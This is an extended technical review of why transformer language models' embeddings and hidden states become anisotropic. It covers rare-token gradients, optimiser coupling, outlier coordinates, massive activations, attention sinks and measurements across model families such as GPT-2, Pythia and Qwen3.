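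| Training tokens | Optimiser | I(W) | Length of mean vector / average vector length | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | Standard Adam | 0.31 | 0.67 | 3.14 |
| 5 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.94 | 0.01 | 3.12 |
| 10 billion | Standard Adam | 0.21 | 0.75 | 3.07 |
| 10 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.91 | 0.02 | 3.03 |
| 20 billion | Standard Adam | 0.10 | 0.82 | 3.03 |
| 20 billion | Coupled Adam | 0.83 | 0.03 | 2.97 |

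If the vectors have similar lengths, a ratio of 0.82 means an average cosine similarity of about 0.67. Under standard Adam the drift grew with the amount of training text, and coupling removed nearly all of it. This is the clearest causal evidence in this line of work, though the figures describe the embedding matrix, not the hidden states. The benefit for prediction was small, and in a 760-million-parameter model trained on 5 billion tokens, the coupled version had slightly higher loss (2.86 against 2.85).

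The gradient argument holds for drift in the embedding matrix because Adam's updates differ from those the theory assumes. Machina and Mercer had cited this difference as a reason to doubt the argument.

### Freezing and gating rare tokens

Yu, Song and colleagues (2021) intervened directly on rare tokens in *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens*. They trained a six-layer transformer on WikiText-103 and divided its vocabulary into frequent (30% of tokens), medium (50%) and rare (20%) groups. Early in training, the rare tokens' vectors separated from the rest, and the other groups followed.

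Yu and colleagues then trained the model again with the rare tokens' vectors frozen at their random starting values. I(W) for the whole vocabulary rose from 0.293 to 0.739. The rare group's score was almost bound to rise, since random vectors are isotropic, but the frequent tokens' score also rose, from 0.426 to 0.840, although their vectors were still being trained. When the rare tokens were unfrozen partway through training, their score fell steeply, and the frequent group's score fell after it. Freezing made the model much worse at predicting rare tokens, raising their perplexity from 814 to 3,018. Total perplexity hardly changed (20.77 and 20.78) because rare tokens make up so little of the text.

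To find out which updates were responsible, they split the gradient of a rare token's vector into three parts:

- (a) the pull towards representations where the token itself is correct;
- (b) the push away from representations where a token outside the rare group is correct;
- (c) the push away from representations where some rare token is correct.

With part (c) switched off and part (b) still active, I(W) was 0.317, barely above the baseline, and perplexity on rare tokens was 645, almost ten times as high as with part (b) switched off. They concluded that part (b) was the main cause.

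Their remedy, adaptive gradient gating, weakens part (b) instead of removing it. The program counts how often each token has appeared over the last epoch and classes a token as rare if its average count per training step falls below a threshold. It then multiplies the push on a rare token by that average, so a token that appears once every 100 steps keeps 1% of its push. A second gate protects the very rarest tokens from contexts in which a less rare token is correct. With the architecture of GPT-2 Medium, trained from scratch on WikiText-103, the results were:

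| | Standard training | With gating | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(W) | 0.377 | 0.813 | |
| Perplexity, all tokens | 15.51 | 15.51 | |
| Perplexity, rare tokens | 438.67 | 75.39 | |
| Distinct tokens predicted | 13,143 | 13,737 | 18,920 |
| Distinct rare tokens predicted | 91 | 345 | 300 |

Without the main gate, I(W) fell back to 0.367. The last row suggests that the model also learns from the pushes when not to predict a rare token, since with most of them removed it predicted more distinct rare tokens than the human text contains.

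Yu and colleagues also give one example in which the standard and gated models each continue a Wikipedia passage about an air force squadron. The standard model wrote "air defence" again and again, and the gated model did not. This one example is not enough to show that isotropy made the difference.

### How the crowding reaches the hidden states

All these experiments measure the vectors in the embedding or unembedding matrix, while the argument of Su and colleagues about repetition concerns hidden states. The gradient of the loss with respect to the final-layer representation links them:

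∂L/∂h = Σ_v p(v) w_v − w_t

If the same vector is added to every w_v, it cancels out of both this expression and the softmax. A drift common to the whole unembedding matrix therefore does not change predictions or push the hidden states together.

Differences in token frequency can push representations together. Averaged over many positions, the gradient with respect to the representation h is the sum of (p̄(v) − f(v)) w_v over the vocabulary, where p̄(v) is the average probability the model gives token v, f(v) is the token's actual frequency, and w_v is its output vector. Early in training the model overestimates the probability of rare tokens, so the average update moves h away from their vectors and towards those of frequent tokens. The rare tokens' vectors also move away from the average h, and each movement reinforces the other. This helps the model, because a component shared by all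 representations then lowers the score of every rare token in every context. The reinforcement stops once the average predicted probabilities match the true frequencies.

Changes to the output vectors also reach the hidden states through the input. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, an arrangement known as weight tying, so when training at the output moves a token's vector, the first layer receives the moved vector as input. The residual stream then carries the change to later layers.

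Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, measured whether a tied table is shaped more by its input role or its output role. They compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. After fitting the best linear map between the tables, they found that the tied table had an average cosine similarity of 0.719 with the untied model's output table and 0.525 with its input table. In the first 1,000 steps of a tied training run, about 70% of the gradient came from the output side.

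They then multiplied the input-side gradients by 5 and trained for 10,000 steps. The tied table's similarity to the untied input table rose from 0.216 to 0.222, and its similarity to the output table fell from 0.384 to 0.369. These changes go in the expected direction, but they are small, come from single training runs, and brought no consistent gain in performance.

For rare tokens the imbalance must be greater, because a token's input vector gets a gradient only when the token appears in the text. *TIDE* (2026) considers a token that makes up 8.3 billionths of the training text, with batches of 16,384 tokens. Such a token appears in about one batch in 7,400, but the softmax pushes its output vector slightly at every position of every batch.

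Many large models, including Llama 3, OLMo 2 and DeepSeek-V3, now avoid the problem by keeping separate input and output embedding tables. Qwen3 ties the two tables only in models of up to 4 billion parameters. However, separate tables do not guarantee isotropy, and the two smallest Pythia models are anisotropic despite having them.

### Confident predictions and cancelling pushes

Machina and Mercer also objected to the gradient argument because updates shrink as the model becomes confident. If the correct token has probability 0.99, the pushes on all the other tokens together amount to only 0.01h. But language never becomes that predictable on average. The largest GPT-2's perplexity of 17.48 on WikiText-103 means it typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1/17. Adam also offsets part of the shrinkage by enlarging small updates.

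A harder objection is that the pushes can cancel. Training averages the gradient over a batch, so if representations spread evenly over all directions, a push away from (2, 1) can cancel a push away from (−2, −1). Rare tokens move together only if the representations already share a direction. The gradient argument therefore better explains how a small drift could grow than how it starts. This is consistent with the training of the smallest Pythia model, which grew more isotropic for nearly half of its training and then rapidly became anisotropic. Machina and Mercer describe the second phase as snowballing but don't explain what triggers it.

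Pre-trained models seem less vulnerable. Zhang, Li and Okumura (2024), in *Reconsidering Degeneration of Token Embeddings with Definitions for Encoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, trained a transformer from scratch to summarise news, and its embeddings fell into a narrow cone. The pre-trained model BART kept the shape of its embeddings after further training on the same task. Even so, BART's rare tokens had an isotropy score, I(W), of 0.515, compared with 0.851 for its frequent ones.

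Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) give frequency a different role in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*. They followed the input embeddings of Pythia and SmolLM2 models during training. The vectors of frequent tokens stayed close to their average position, while those of rare tokens moved further away, with a correlation of about −0.5 between log frequency and distance. They treat embeddings as points on a curved surface and argue that staying so close to the average hides the surface's curvature, so training strengthens the few directions in which the representations already vary. In two EuroBERT models, which learn by filling in masked words, the correlation was weak or absent.

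Rare tokens cannot be the only cause of anisotropy, because character-level models have very few rare tokens and their representations are also anisotropic.

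## How outlier coordinates and self-attention make representations alike

Rare tokens explain only part of the anisotropy, so researchers have also looked for causes in the transformer itself. They have focused on a few coordinates with far larger values than the rest, and on self-attention, which combines information across tokens. There is strong evidence that these coordinates dominate cosine similarity, but the evidence that attention causes anisotropy is mostly correlational.

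### Cosine similarity, split by coordinate

Cosine similarity is a sum over coordinates, so one can calculate how much each coordinate supplies. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, defined the contribution of coordinate i to the similarity of u and v as

CC_i(u, v) = u_i v_i / (|u| |v|)

The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, to which the first coordinate contributes 100/101 and the second −1/101. The average contributions of all coordinates over many random pairs of tokens add up to the corpus-level similarity.

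Timkey and van Schijndel ran four transformers, each with 768 coordinates, on 85,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and sampled 500,000 pairs. The table shows one or two of the most anisotropic layers of each model.

| Model, layer | Average cosine | Share from the top coordinate | Share from the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.640 | 0.275 | 0.809 |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.972 |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.889 |
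| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 0.663 | 0.945 |
| XLNet, 11 | 0.981 | 0.996 | 0.997 |

In word2vec and GloVe, no coordinate supplied much more than a tenth of the total.

Timkey and van Schijndel go slightly too far in concluding that anisotropy is an artefact of cosine similarity's sensitivity to a few outliers, and not a property of the whole space. In GPT-2's last layer, the top three coordinates contribute about 0.860 of the average cosine similarity of 0.885, and the other 765 contribute 0.025. But the top three also make up at least 86% of the vectors' squared length, so deleting them shortens the vectors. If this share is similar for all tokens, the remaining coordinates have an average cosine of at least 0.025/0.14, or about 0.18.

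The dominant coordinates lie far from 0. In XLNet's last layer, one coordinate has a mean of 180, while the others average −0.084 with a standard deviation of 0.77. A coordinate that varies widely can also determine which pairs look similar, whatever its mean. To test for this, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top coordinates and checked how well the similarities computed without them predicted the original ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the new similarities explained 82% of the variance in the originals with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed. In layer 11 of BERT, they explained less than 5% with one removed.

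### What standardising does

Standardising subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates count about equally. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether this brings a model's similarities closer to human ones, using four datasets in which people had rated how alike two words are. For each word, they averaged its representations over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising improved the match in every layer of every model except some early layers of BERT. The last layers seemed to have lost most of their information about word meaning before standardising, but afterwards they matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers or better.

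Subtracting the mean alone did not help much in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because their outlier coordinates also vary widely.

Standardising corrects the measurement but doesn't change the network, so a method that compares raw vectors, such as contrastive search, still gets similarities dominated by a few coordinates.

The outlier coordinates also respond to position and punctuation. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of different texts had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the tokens were. Tokens in other positions were less alike, but their similarity still averaged 0.623. First tokens cannot directly explain this second average because it excludes them. They would also barely change an average over all positions, since in 128-token texts only about one random pair in 16,000 consists of two first tokens.

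### What breaks without the outliers

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found that deleting outlier coordinates can severely damage a model, so these coordinates do more than distort a measurement. They looked for coordinates where the learned multiplier and added constant in a layer's output normalisation both lay at least three standard deviations from the average in at least half of the layers. The standard BERT has two such coordinates.

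Setting both numbers to zero at these two coordinates in all 12 layers changes 48 parameters. This raised BERT's loss on masked words from 2.30 to 4.53, whereas doing the same at two random coordinates gave 2.31. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85, which corresponds to perplexity increasing from about 7 to about 2,600. RoBERTa had filled the gaps in a passage about the film *Ghostbusters* sensibly, but after the change it produced "lock was never on June 8".

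The damage depends on weights having adapted to the outliers. When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled the two coordinates in a BERT already fine-tuned to rate sentence similarity, its score fell by 44.1 points. Disabling them before fine-tuning lowered the score by only 1.6 points. In GPT-2 Large, disabling the single coordinate whose removal did the most harm raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six coordinates multiplied the perplexity by more than 300.

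In another experiment, Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate in one layer at a time and measured how far the predicted probabilities moved. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity had almost no influence on the predictions. This seems to differ from Kovaleva and colleagues' result because they disabled outliers throughout the network. When they disabled them only in the last layer, BERT also still worked. The middle layers depend on outlier coordinates, but the final prediction hardly does. Since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the softmax output, GPT-2's largest final-layer coordinates must shift the scores of plausible next tokens by almost equal amounts.

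### Massive activations

Some extreme values occur only on particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as a hidden-state entry that exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In a middle layer of LLaMA2-7B, the largest entry was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. A short sentence produces about 40,000 entries in such a layer, and at most four of them were massive. These were in two fixed coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. In GPT-2, massive activations occur only on the first token.

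An outlier coordinate is large for most tokens, whereas a massive activation affects too few tokens to raise, alone, the average similarity between token representations in a long text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in the 13B model, and none of them held massive activations.

Massive activations explain why first tokens have nearly the same hidden states. Before attention, a Llama model rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. If a first token has the average massive activations of LLaMA2-7B, 2,557 and −1,507, and its other 4,094 entries have a typical size of 0.5, rescaling reduces the two large entries to about 55 and −32 and the others to about 0.01. Another first token with the same two large entries and completely different small ones would have a cosine similarity of 0.9999 with it, so the vector that attention receives contains almost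 no trace of which token it was.

Massive activations carry almost no information about the text, but the network fails without them. Sun, Chen and colleagues changed the four largest activations in LLaMA2-7B at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity, while setting them to their average values over other texts left it at 5.47. The activations therefore work as constants stored in the hidden states.

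### How they arise, and attention sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the process in Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This map turns its vector towards a particular direction s. One or two early feed-forward blocks then amplify whatever lies along s. In the affected coordinates the output is approximately

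λ (s · h)²

with a very large λ, so doubling the alignment with s quadruples the result. In Llama 2 7B this happens in the second layer, and 99.65% of the vocabulary develops massive activations when placed at the start of a text. Full stops and line breaks can follow the same path because early attention heads give most of their weight to the token itself. The residual stream carries the values through the middle layers, until late blocks add nearly equal values of the opposite sign.

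An attention head multiplies each normalised hidden state by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key determines how much weight j gets in the output for i, and the softmax makes the weights add up to 1. The head's output for token i is the weighted sum of the values.

A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it always attends to something. With 100 tokens and equal scores, each token gets 1% of the weight and the output is the average of their values. If one token's key scores 8 higher than the rest for every query, that token gets 97% of the weight. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. First tokens suit this role because their normalised vectors, and therefore their keys, are nearly constant from text to text. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that queries tend to have positive cosine similarity with the keys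 of tokens that carry massive activations and negative similarity with other keys.

There is better evidence for the stages than for the amplifier formula proposed to explain them. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) shows that in Llama-2-7B the length of the first token's vector and its share of attention both jump around layer 2. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also traces massive activations to one layer, after which their direction stays stable and representations become less diverse. However, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the assumption behind a 2026 account, apparently the one that gives the amplifier formula, holds approximately in only one of six models. It proposes instead that some columns of the feed-forward weights already have the shape of massive activations.

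Attention sinks may be one way the first token makes the representations of all the others alike. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the update a token receives from the sinks is nearly identical for every token in a text, and very similar across texts. Drift means adding the same vector to every hidden state, which this update nearly does. That this makes representations more alike is an inference, because they measured how constant the update is, not how much it raises cosine similarity.

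### Designs that shrink massive activations

Sun, Chen and colleagues reasoned that if the network uses massive activations as constants, it should not need them when the constants are supplied directly. They trained a small GPT-2 in which every attention head had one extra learned key and value that did not depend on the text. This model performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations.

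Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one design choice at a time. The sink ratio measures how common attention sinks are.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, with only queries and keys normalised on input | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
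| Bounded function on each entry instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention heads of 8 dimensions instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

The middle rows show that attention sinks can form without massive activations. Normalising the whole vector makes massive activations a convenient way to form a sink, but a network without that option forms sinks another way. Neither attention sinks nor massive activations are necessary for good prediction.

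Gated attention removes both. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply each head's output by a number between 0 and 1 that the network computes from the current token:

Y′ = Y ⊙ sigmoid(X W)

Here Y is the head's output, X the normalised hidden states and W a learned matrix. A gate near 0 lets a head contribute almost nothing, so it no longer needs a sink. With the gate, the average share of attention on the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, of which 2.5 billion are active for any one token, perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. Training also became more stable, and the gated model reached its best result at a learning rate that made the standard model diverge. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed that the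 gate must depend on the current hidden state, since gates that depended only on position or on the token's embedding left strong sinks in place.

Their comparisons cover perplexity, sinks and the largest activation, but not average cosine similarity. If sinks are a major source of drift, gated models should have more isotropic hidden states, and measuring their average cosine similarity would test this directly.

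### Extreme coordinates as controls

In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) treat extreme coordinates as useful parts of the model. They switched off one coordinate at a time in all layers of Qwen-3-8B and measured accuracy on the 57 subjects of MMLU. Removing the most important coordinate for each subject cut average accuracy from 73.3% to 22.0%, and removing the hundredth most important cut it by 1.3 points. The 51-point drop is far too large to be noise, but the small drops mean little, because each subject had only 50 test questions and picking the worst of thousands of coordinates exaggerates the damage.

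Large average values are an easy way to find important coordinates. For each subject, Roh and colleagues ranked coordinates by the size of their activations on 50 other questions, and the top 100 contained 89% of the ten most damaging coordinates. Some of these respond to recognisable content. In a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, coordinate 1046 is large on numbers and arithmetic signs, and 2106 on terms such as "ATP" and "phosphorylation". A coordinate can also serve as a constant on one token and carry information on others. Coordinate 334 reaches 2,048 on the marker that opens a text, but on later tokens it responds to words that name the topic.

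They then steered the model by adding to its hidden states the difference between average activations on desired and undesired examples. Changing only the 100 selected coordinates gave higher accuracy than changing every coordinate in 34 of 57 subjects. A fair coin would give at least 34 heads in 57 flips about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the restriction helps. The masking results better support the view that extreme coordinates are important to how the model works.

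### Anisotropy in models of characters, speech and images

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, studied models to which the rare-token theory should not apply. They first measured average cosine similarity in four families of models that build their representations from characters or bytes. All were clearly anisotropic in at least one layer, and models that both read and predict characters or bytes seemed more anisotropic than the others. The decoder of ByT5, a byte-level model that generates text, was extremely anisotropic.

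Characters are an imperfect test because they also differ in frequency. In a vocabulary of 256 byte values, the pushes on a token balance the pulls when it makes up one position in 256, and the letter q is rarer than that in English. The theory applies less directly to speech and images. In three speech models, every layer had an average similarity of at least 0.2. Two of the four image transformers, BEiT and DEiT, were also anisotropic in some layers, while most convolutional image networks, which do not rely on self-attention in the same way, were nearly isotropic.

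The other two image transformers, ViT and MiT, had low similarity in all layers. They and the isotropic Pythia models that Machina and Mercer found contradict the paper's title if "inherent" means unavoidable. The survey shows only that anisotropy is common in transformers across several kinds of data.

Godey and colleagues also tested whether drift explains the similarity by checking whether similarity rises and falls with the length of the mean vector across a model's layers. In the 2024 paper, the two are correlated for image transformers and mostly uncorrelated for convolutional networks. An earlier version, *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023), drew the opposite conclusion for both. The test is also poor, because a layer can have a longer mean vector but lower similarity if the spread around the mean has grown even more.

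### Drift and sharp attention

To study the architecture without the effects of training, Godey and colleagues fed 16 sequences of 512 random embeddings to a single BERT layer with random weights. They added the same random vector b to every input and gradually increased its norm. At every norm, the outputs were slightly more similar to each other than the inputs were. As the norm grew, attention became sharper, with higher maximum weights and lower minimum ones, though this effect was slight when b was small.

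One can see why by writing each query as a shared part Q plus an individual part q_i, and each key as K plus k_j. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score of token j for token i is

(Q + q_i) · (K + k_j) = q_i · k_j + Q · k_j + q_i · K + Q · K

The last two terms don't depend on j, so they cancel in the softmax. The term Q · k_j remains and is the same for every i, so a drift in the queries makes all tokens favour the same few keys. If Q is (3, 0) and three keys are (2, 0), (3, 0) and (4, 0), this term alone gives them weights of 0.002, 0.05 and 0.95.

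Godey and colleagues then followed queries and keys through the training of MultiBERT, a set of BERT models released with intermediate checkpoints. For each attention head, they computed the average query and the average key over 128 Wikipedia passages. During training, the two averages came to lie along one line in almost every head, pointing the same way in the first layers and opposite ways in the last. This is unlikely to happen by chance in a head's 64 dimensions. Over the same period, attention became sharper in all layers. Runs from other random initializations gave similar results.

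They argue that the alignment helps attention focus on particular tokens by making the dot products of queries and keys larger. But in the equation, the product of the average query and the average key, Q · K, cancels in the softmax however large it becomes, so sharp attention has to come from differences between keys along the direction of Q. The alignment may be a by-product of such differences, for example if the keys of a few tokens extend far in that direction and shift the average key the same way.

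Godey and colleagues show that adding drift to an untrained layer sharpens its attention, and that drift and sharpness grow together in training. They conjecture that training favours sharp attention and that this produces the drift. They acknowledge that they correlate factors without demonstrating causes, and that sharp attention might be possible without anisotropy.

### Directions fixed early in training

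Besides their theory that training strengthens the directions in which embeddings already vary, Bernas and colleagues give an argument based on architecture. They assume that embeddings lie on a curved surface, and they split a token's deviation from a local centre into a part v along the surface and a part n that comes from the curvature. If v has size t, n has a size of about t². Attention multiplies pairs of representations, so its scores contain terms of size t², t³ and t⁴. With t = 0.1, these are 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, so v dominates. The residual stream then carries v to later layers, each of which can strengthen it again.

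Bernas and colleagues tested the idea on ten models, including the Pythia, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT families. From checkpoints in the first 30% of training, they extracted the few directions in which hidden states varied most. They compared how much of the training gradient fell into these directions and into an equal number of perpendicular ones. At the input to the last layer of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, the extracted directions received 65 times as much gradient per dimension as the perpendicular ones early in training and 18 times as much in the last 30%. In the smallest EuroBERT, the ratio fell from 19 to 1.7, which was no longer distinguishable from chance.

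This result is partly expected because the gradient of a layer's weights is a sum of input vectors, each multiplied by an error signal, so directions in which the inputs vary more usually receive more of the gradient. The late-training figures are more informative because the directions came from much earlier checkpoints and still received a large share of the gradient in several models.

A second test removed the early directions from the gradient and measured its isotropy with a variant of IsoScore. In the same SmolLM2 layer, early in training, this raised the score by 7%, while removing perpendicular directions changed it by less than 0.1%. In the last layer of the smallest Pythia, late in training, removing the early directions lowered the score by 2.5%. These scores describe gradients, and the inference from uneven gradients to uneven hidden states rests on the theory. Bernas and colleagues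 limit their account to early training and leave open how the loss later selects some directions over others.

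## Whether later model families are still anisotropic

Most language models since GPT-2 are still strongly anisotropic in their middle layers. In the final layer, from which they predict the next token, many are far more isotropic than the smallest GPT-2. Alibaba's 2025 Qwen3 family seems to be an exception in at least some languages. Published conclusions conflict mainly because researchers measured different layers, tokens or vector properties.

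### The survey of 38 models

In 2022, Su and Collier tested whether anisotropy is common among models of GPT-2's type. Earlier work that called such models anisotropic, including the paper that introduced SimCTG, had looked only at GPT-2 small. Su and Collier ran 38 models, covering 16 languages, on Wikipedia text in the matching language. Their isotropy score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between tokens of the same text in the final layer, so GPT-2 small's score of 0.10 means an average similarity of 0.90.

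| Models | Parameters | Isotropy score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 117M, 345M, 774M, 1.6B | 0.10, 0.25, 0.70, 0.72 |
| GPT-Neo (EleutherAI) | 125M, 1.3B, 2.7B | 0.68, 0.55, 0.60 |
| OPT (Meta) | seven models, 125M to 30B | 0.66 to 0.75 |
| 24 models in 15 other languages | 117M to about 1.6B | 0.53 or higher |

They concluded that only the two smaller English GPT-2 models are anisotropic.

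A score just above 0.50 is weak evidence of an even spread, though. In a text of 100 tokens, 70 vectors could have exactly the same direction while the other 30 are perpendicular to them and to each other. Pairs among the 70 would make up 4,830 of the 9,900 ordered pairs, so the average similarity would be 0.49 and the score 0.51. The model would count as isotropic by Su and Collier's standard, even though 70% of its token vectors pointed the same way. Real models are unlikely to look like this, but an average cannot rule it out. GPT-Neo 1.3B, at 0.55, and a small Arabic GPT-2, at 0.53, are both close to 0.50.

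This finding also applies only to the final layer. Su and Collier found that GPT-Neo's intermediate layers were generally less isotropic than GPT-2's. In the OPT family, smaller models had more isotropic intermediate layers than larger ones.

### Pythia: similar in the middle, spread out at the end

Machina and Mercer measured corpus-level similarity in EleutherAI's Pythia models, using text from the models' training data. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, similarity was high in the middle layers, then dropped sharply in the last transformer layer and the final normalisation, ending at 0.14, an angle of about 82 degrees. The 1.4-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. In the 70M and 160M models, similarity was fairly low in the middle layers and jumped at the very end.

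In the 6.9B model, occurrences of the same token in different contexts had an average similarity of 0.50. If the 0.14 similarity between random tokens comes from drift, token identity accounts for about (0.50 − 0.14)/(1 − 0.14), or 42%, of what remains without it, and context accounts for the rest.

The unembedding matrices gave the same ranking. In Pythia models with at least 410 million parameters, the partition-function score I(W) lay between 0.73 and 0.82, whereas the best score in earlier studies of transformers was 0.52. Subtracting the mean vector brought these matrices close to perfect isotropy, so their anisotropy was nearly all drift. The same subtraction barely made Falcon-7B more isotropic, so its vectors must be uneven in some other way.

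Because EleutherAI saved Pythia's weights throughout training, Machina and Mercer could follow three models across 21 checkpoints. In the 70M model, I(W) fell sharply from its random starting point, recovered, and then began to fall again about a third of the way through training, until the matrix was almost completely anisotropic. In the 6.9B model, I(W) declined gently and settled at about 0.77. The 70M model did worse on language tasks as its isotropy fell, but the two larger models showed no consistent relation between isotropy and performance. A correlation within a single training run is weak evidence of causation.

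Machina and Mercer then looked for the difference in the final normalisation, with its learned multiplier g and added vector b. If the normalised vectors have no shared component before this last rescaling, their average cosine similarity after it is approximately

|b|² / (|g|² + |b|²)

With b as long as g, this gives 0.5. With b 0.4 times as long, it gives 0.14, the value found in the 6.9B model, and with b a tenth as long it gives 0.01. In the isotropic Pythia models, b stayed short throughout training while g grew steadily. In the 70M model, both grew as isotropy fell. In the larger models, the final normalisation made the representations more isotropic than they were just before it, which theorists had assumed would not happen. Machina and Mercer do not claim that a short b causes the isotropy, since both could follow from something else in training.

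They suspected that separate input and output embedding tables help, because their most isotropic models all had them. Their own comparisons weaken this idea. GPT-NeoX-20B has separate tables and resembles Pythia closely in design and training data, but it was clearly less isotropic. A model from the LLM360 project, released with 360 checkpoints, also has separate tables and scored poorly, though it does not end with the same normalisation, which could also explain its score.

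### Qwen3 and SmolLM3

The broadest recent comparison is *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026). It covers 21 models with 125 million to 14 billion parameters. They come from OPT, the multilingual families BLOOM and XGLM, Qwen3, and SmolLM3, a small open model that Hugging Face released in 2025. The researchers ran each model on the same 1,012 sentences in ten languages and averaged the cosine similarity of 5,000 random pairs of hidden states at every layer.

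In every model, similarity exceeded 0.85 somewhere in the middle of the network. Some layers of OPT and Qwen3 reached 0.99. In BLOOM, OPT, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, similarity rose quickly after the input, stayed high for most of the network and dropped sharply in the last two layers. XGLM varied more, and similarity in its 4.5-billion-parameter model dipped to 0.57 halfway through the network.

Similarities this high can come from very differently distributed vectors. Holmström and colleagues also counted how many principal components it takes to cover 98% of the variance. At layer 19 of OPT-6.7B, where the average similarity was 0.99, it took 3,477 out of 4,096. The vectors there are therefore spread over most directions around their mean, but the mean is about ten times as far from the origin as a typical vector is from the mean. At layer 14 of Qwen3-8B, the average similarity was also 0.99,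 but it took only two components. The procedure didn't allow fewer than two, so one might have been enough.

Massive activations on a few tokens could explain why one coordinate has most of the variance, but not Qwen3's average cosine of 0.99. If 3% of tokens are first tokens with a value of 3,000 in one coordinate, and everything else is noise with variance 1 in 4,096 coordinates, that coordinate has a variance of about 262,000, or 98.5% of the total. But most random pairs contain no first token, so ordinary tokens in Qwen3 must also be nearly parallel to produce such a high average cosine.

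The dominant directions seem to hold little information about the text. Holmström and colleagues trained classifiers to identify which of the ten languages a hidden state came from. In the middle layers of Qwen3, SmolLM3 and the largest BLOOM, classifiers given only the dominant directions did no better than chance, while those given only the remaining directions were right 96 to 99% of the time. Qwen3 and SmolLM3 were also the best at transferring what they had learned in English to other languages, so extreme anisotropy in the middle layers did not prevent good performance.

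Nearly all these figures describe base models, before the instruction tuning that turns them into assistants. Tuning can change the geometry. At the layers Holmström and colleagues examined, the smallest BLOOM model needed 20 components before tuning and two after it. They report that tuning affected their measures much less in larger models.

### The final layer of Llama, Gemma and Qwen

Anisotropy can drop sharply in the last two layers without reaching a low value. In *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations*, Meyer and Buys (2026) studied the final layer of nine models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, using text in 30 languages. They then trained the models further on ten African languages, with and without a penalty on cosine similarity.

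The penalty lowered the average final-layer similarity of Qwen3 8B by 0.691. Because the average over a large set of vectors cannot fall noticeably below 0, the original model's similarity must have been at least about 0.69 in these languages. The same reasoning gives minimums of 0.62 for Qwen3 1.7B, 0.49 for Qwen3 4B, 0.20 for Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.2 for the Gemma 3 models. Qwen3 8B therefore lacks the isotropic final layer of the large Pythia models, at least for African languages.

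The IsoScore of Qwen3 8B did not change in the first three decimal places, although its average cosine fell so far.

Anisotropy also varies with how much training text a language has. In the final layer of Llama 3.1 8B, languages with less web text had more similar representations, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between a language's share of web text and its cosine similarity. The correlation was negative in the final layer of all nine models, though only −0.25 in Gemma 3 12B. Amharic was an exception, perhaps because it was the only language in the study with a non-Latin script and shares no word pieces with the others. Measurements on English Wikipedia may therefore understate anisotropy in a model's other languages.

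Gemma 2, an earlier Google family, has a milder form of GPT-2's drift. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages each vocabulary token's hidden states over its contexts, then divides the typical distance of these averages from their common centre by the centre's distance from the origin. In GPT-2 the ratio was about 0.8 in the early and middle layers and fell to 0.3 in the last. In Gemma 2 it began above 1 and settled at 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers.

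If r is this ratio, the average cosine is roughly 1/(1 + r²). This gives about 0.61 for GPT-2's early and middle layers and 0.92 for its last, close to what Ethayarajh and others measured directly. For the deeper layers of Gemma 2, it gives 0.67 to 0.74. Averaging over contexts removes some of the variation between individual tokens, so the true token-level cosines are probably somewhat lower.

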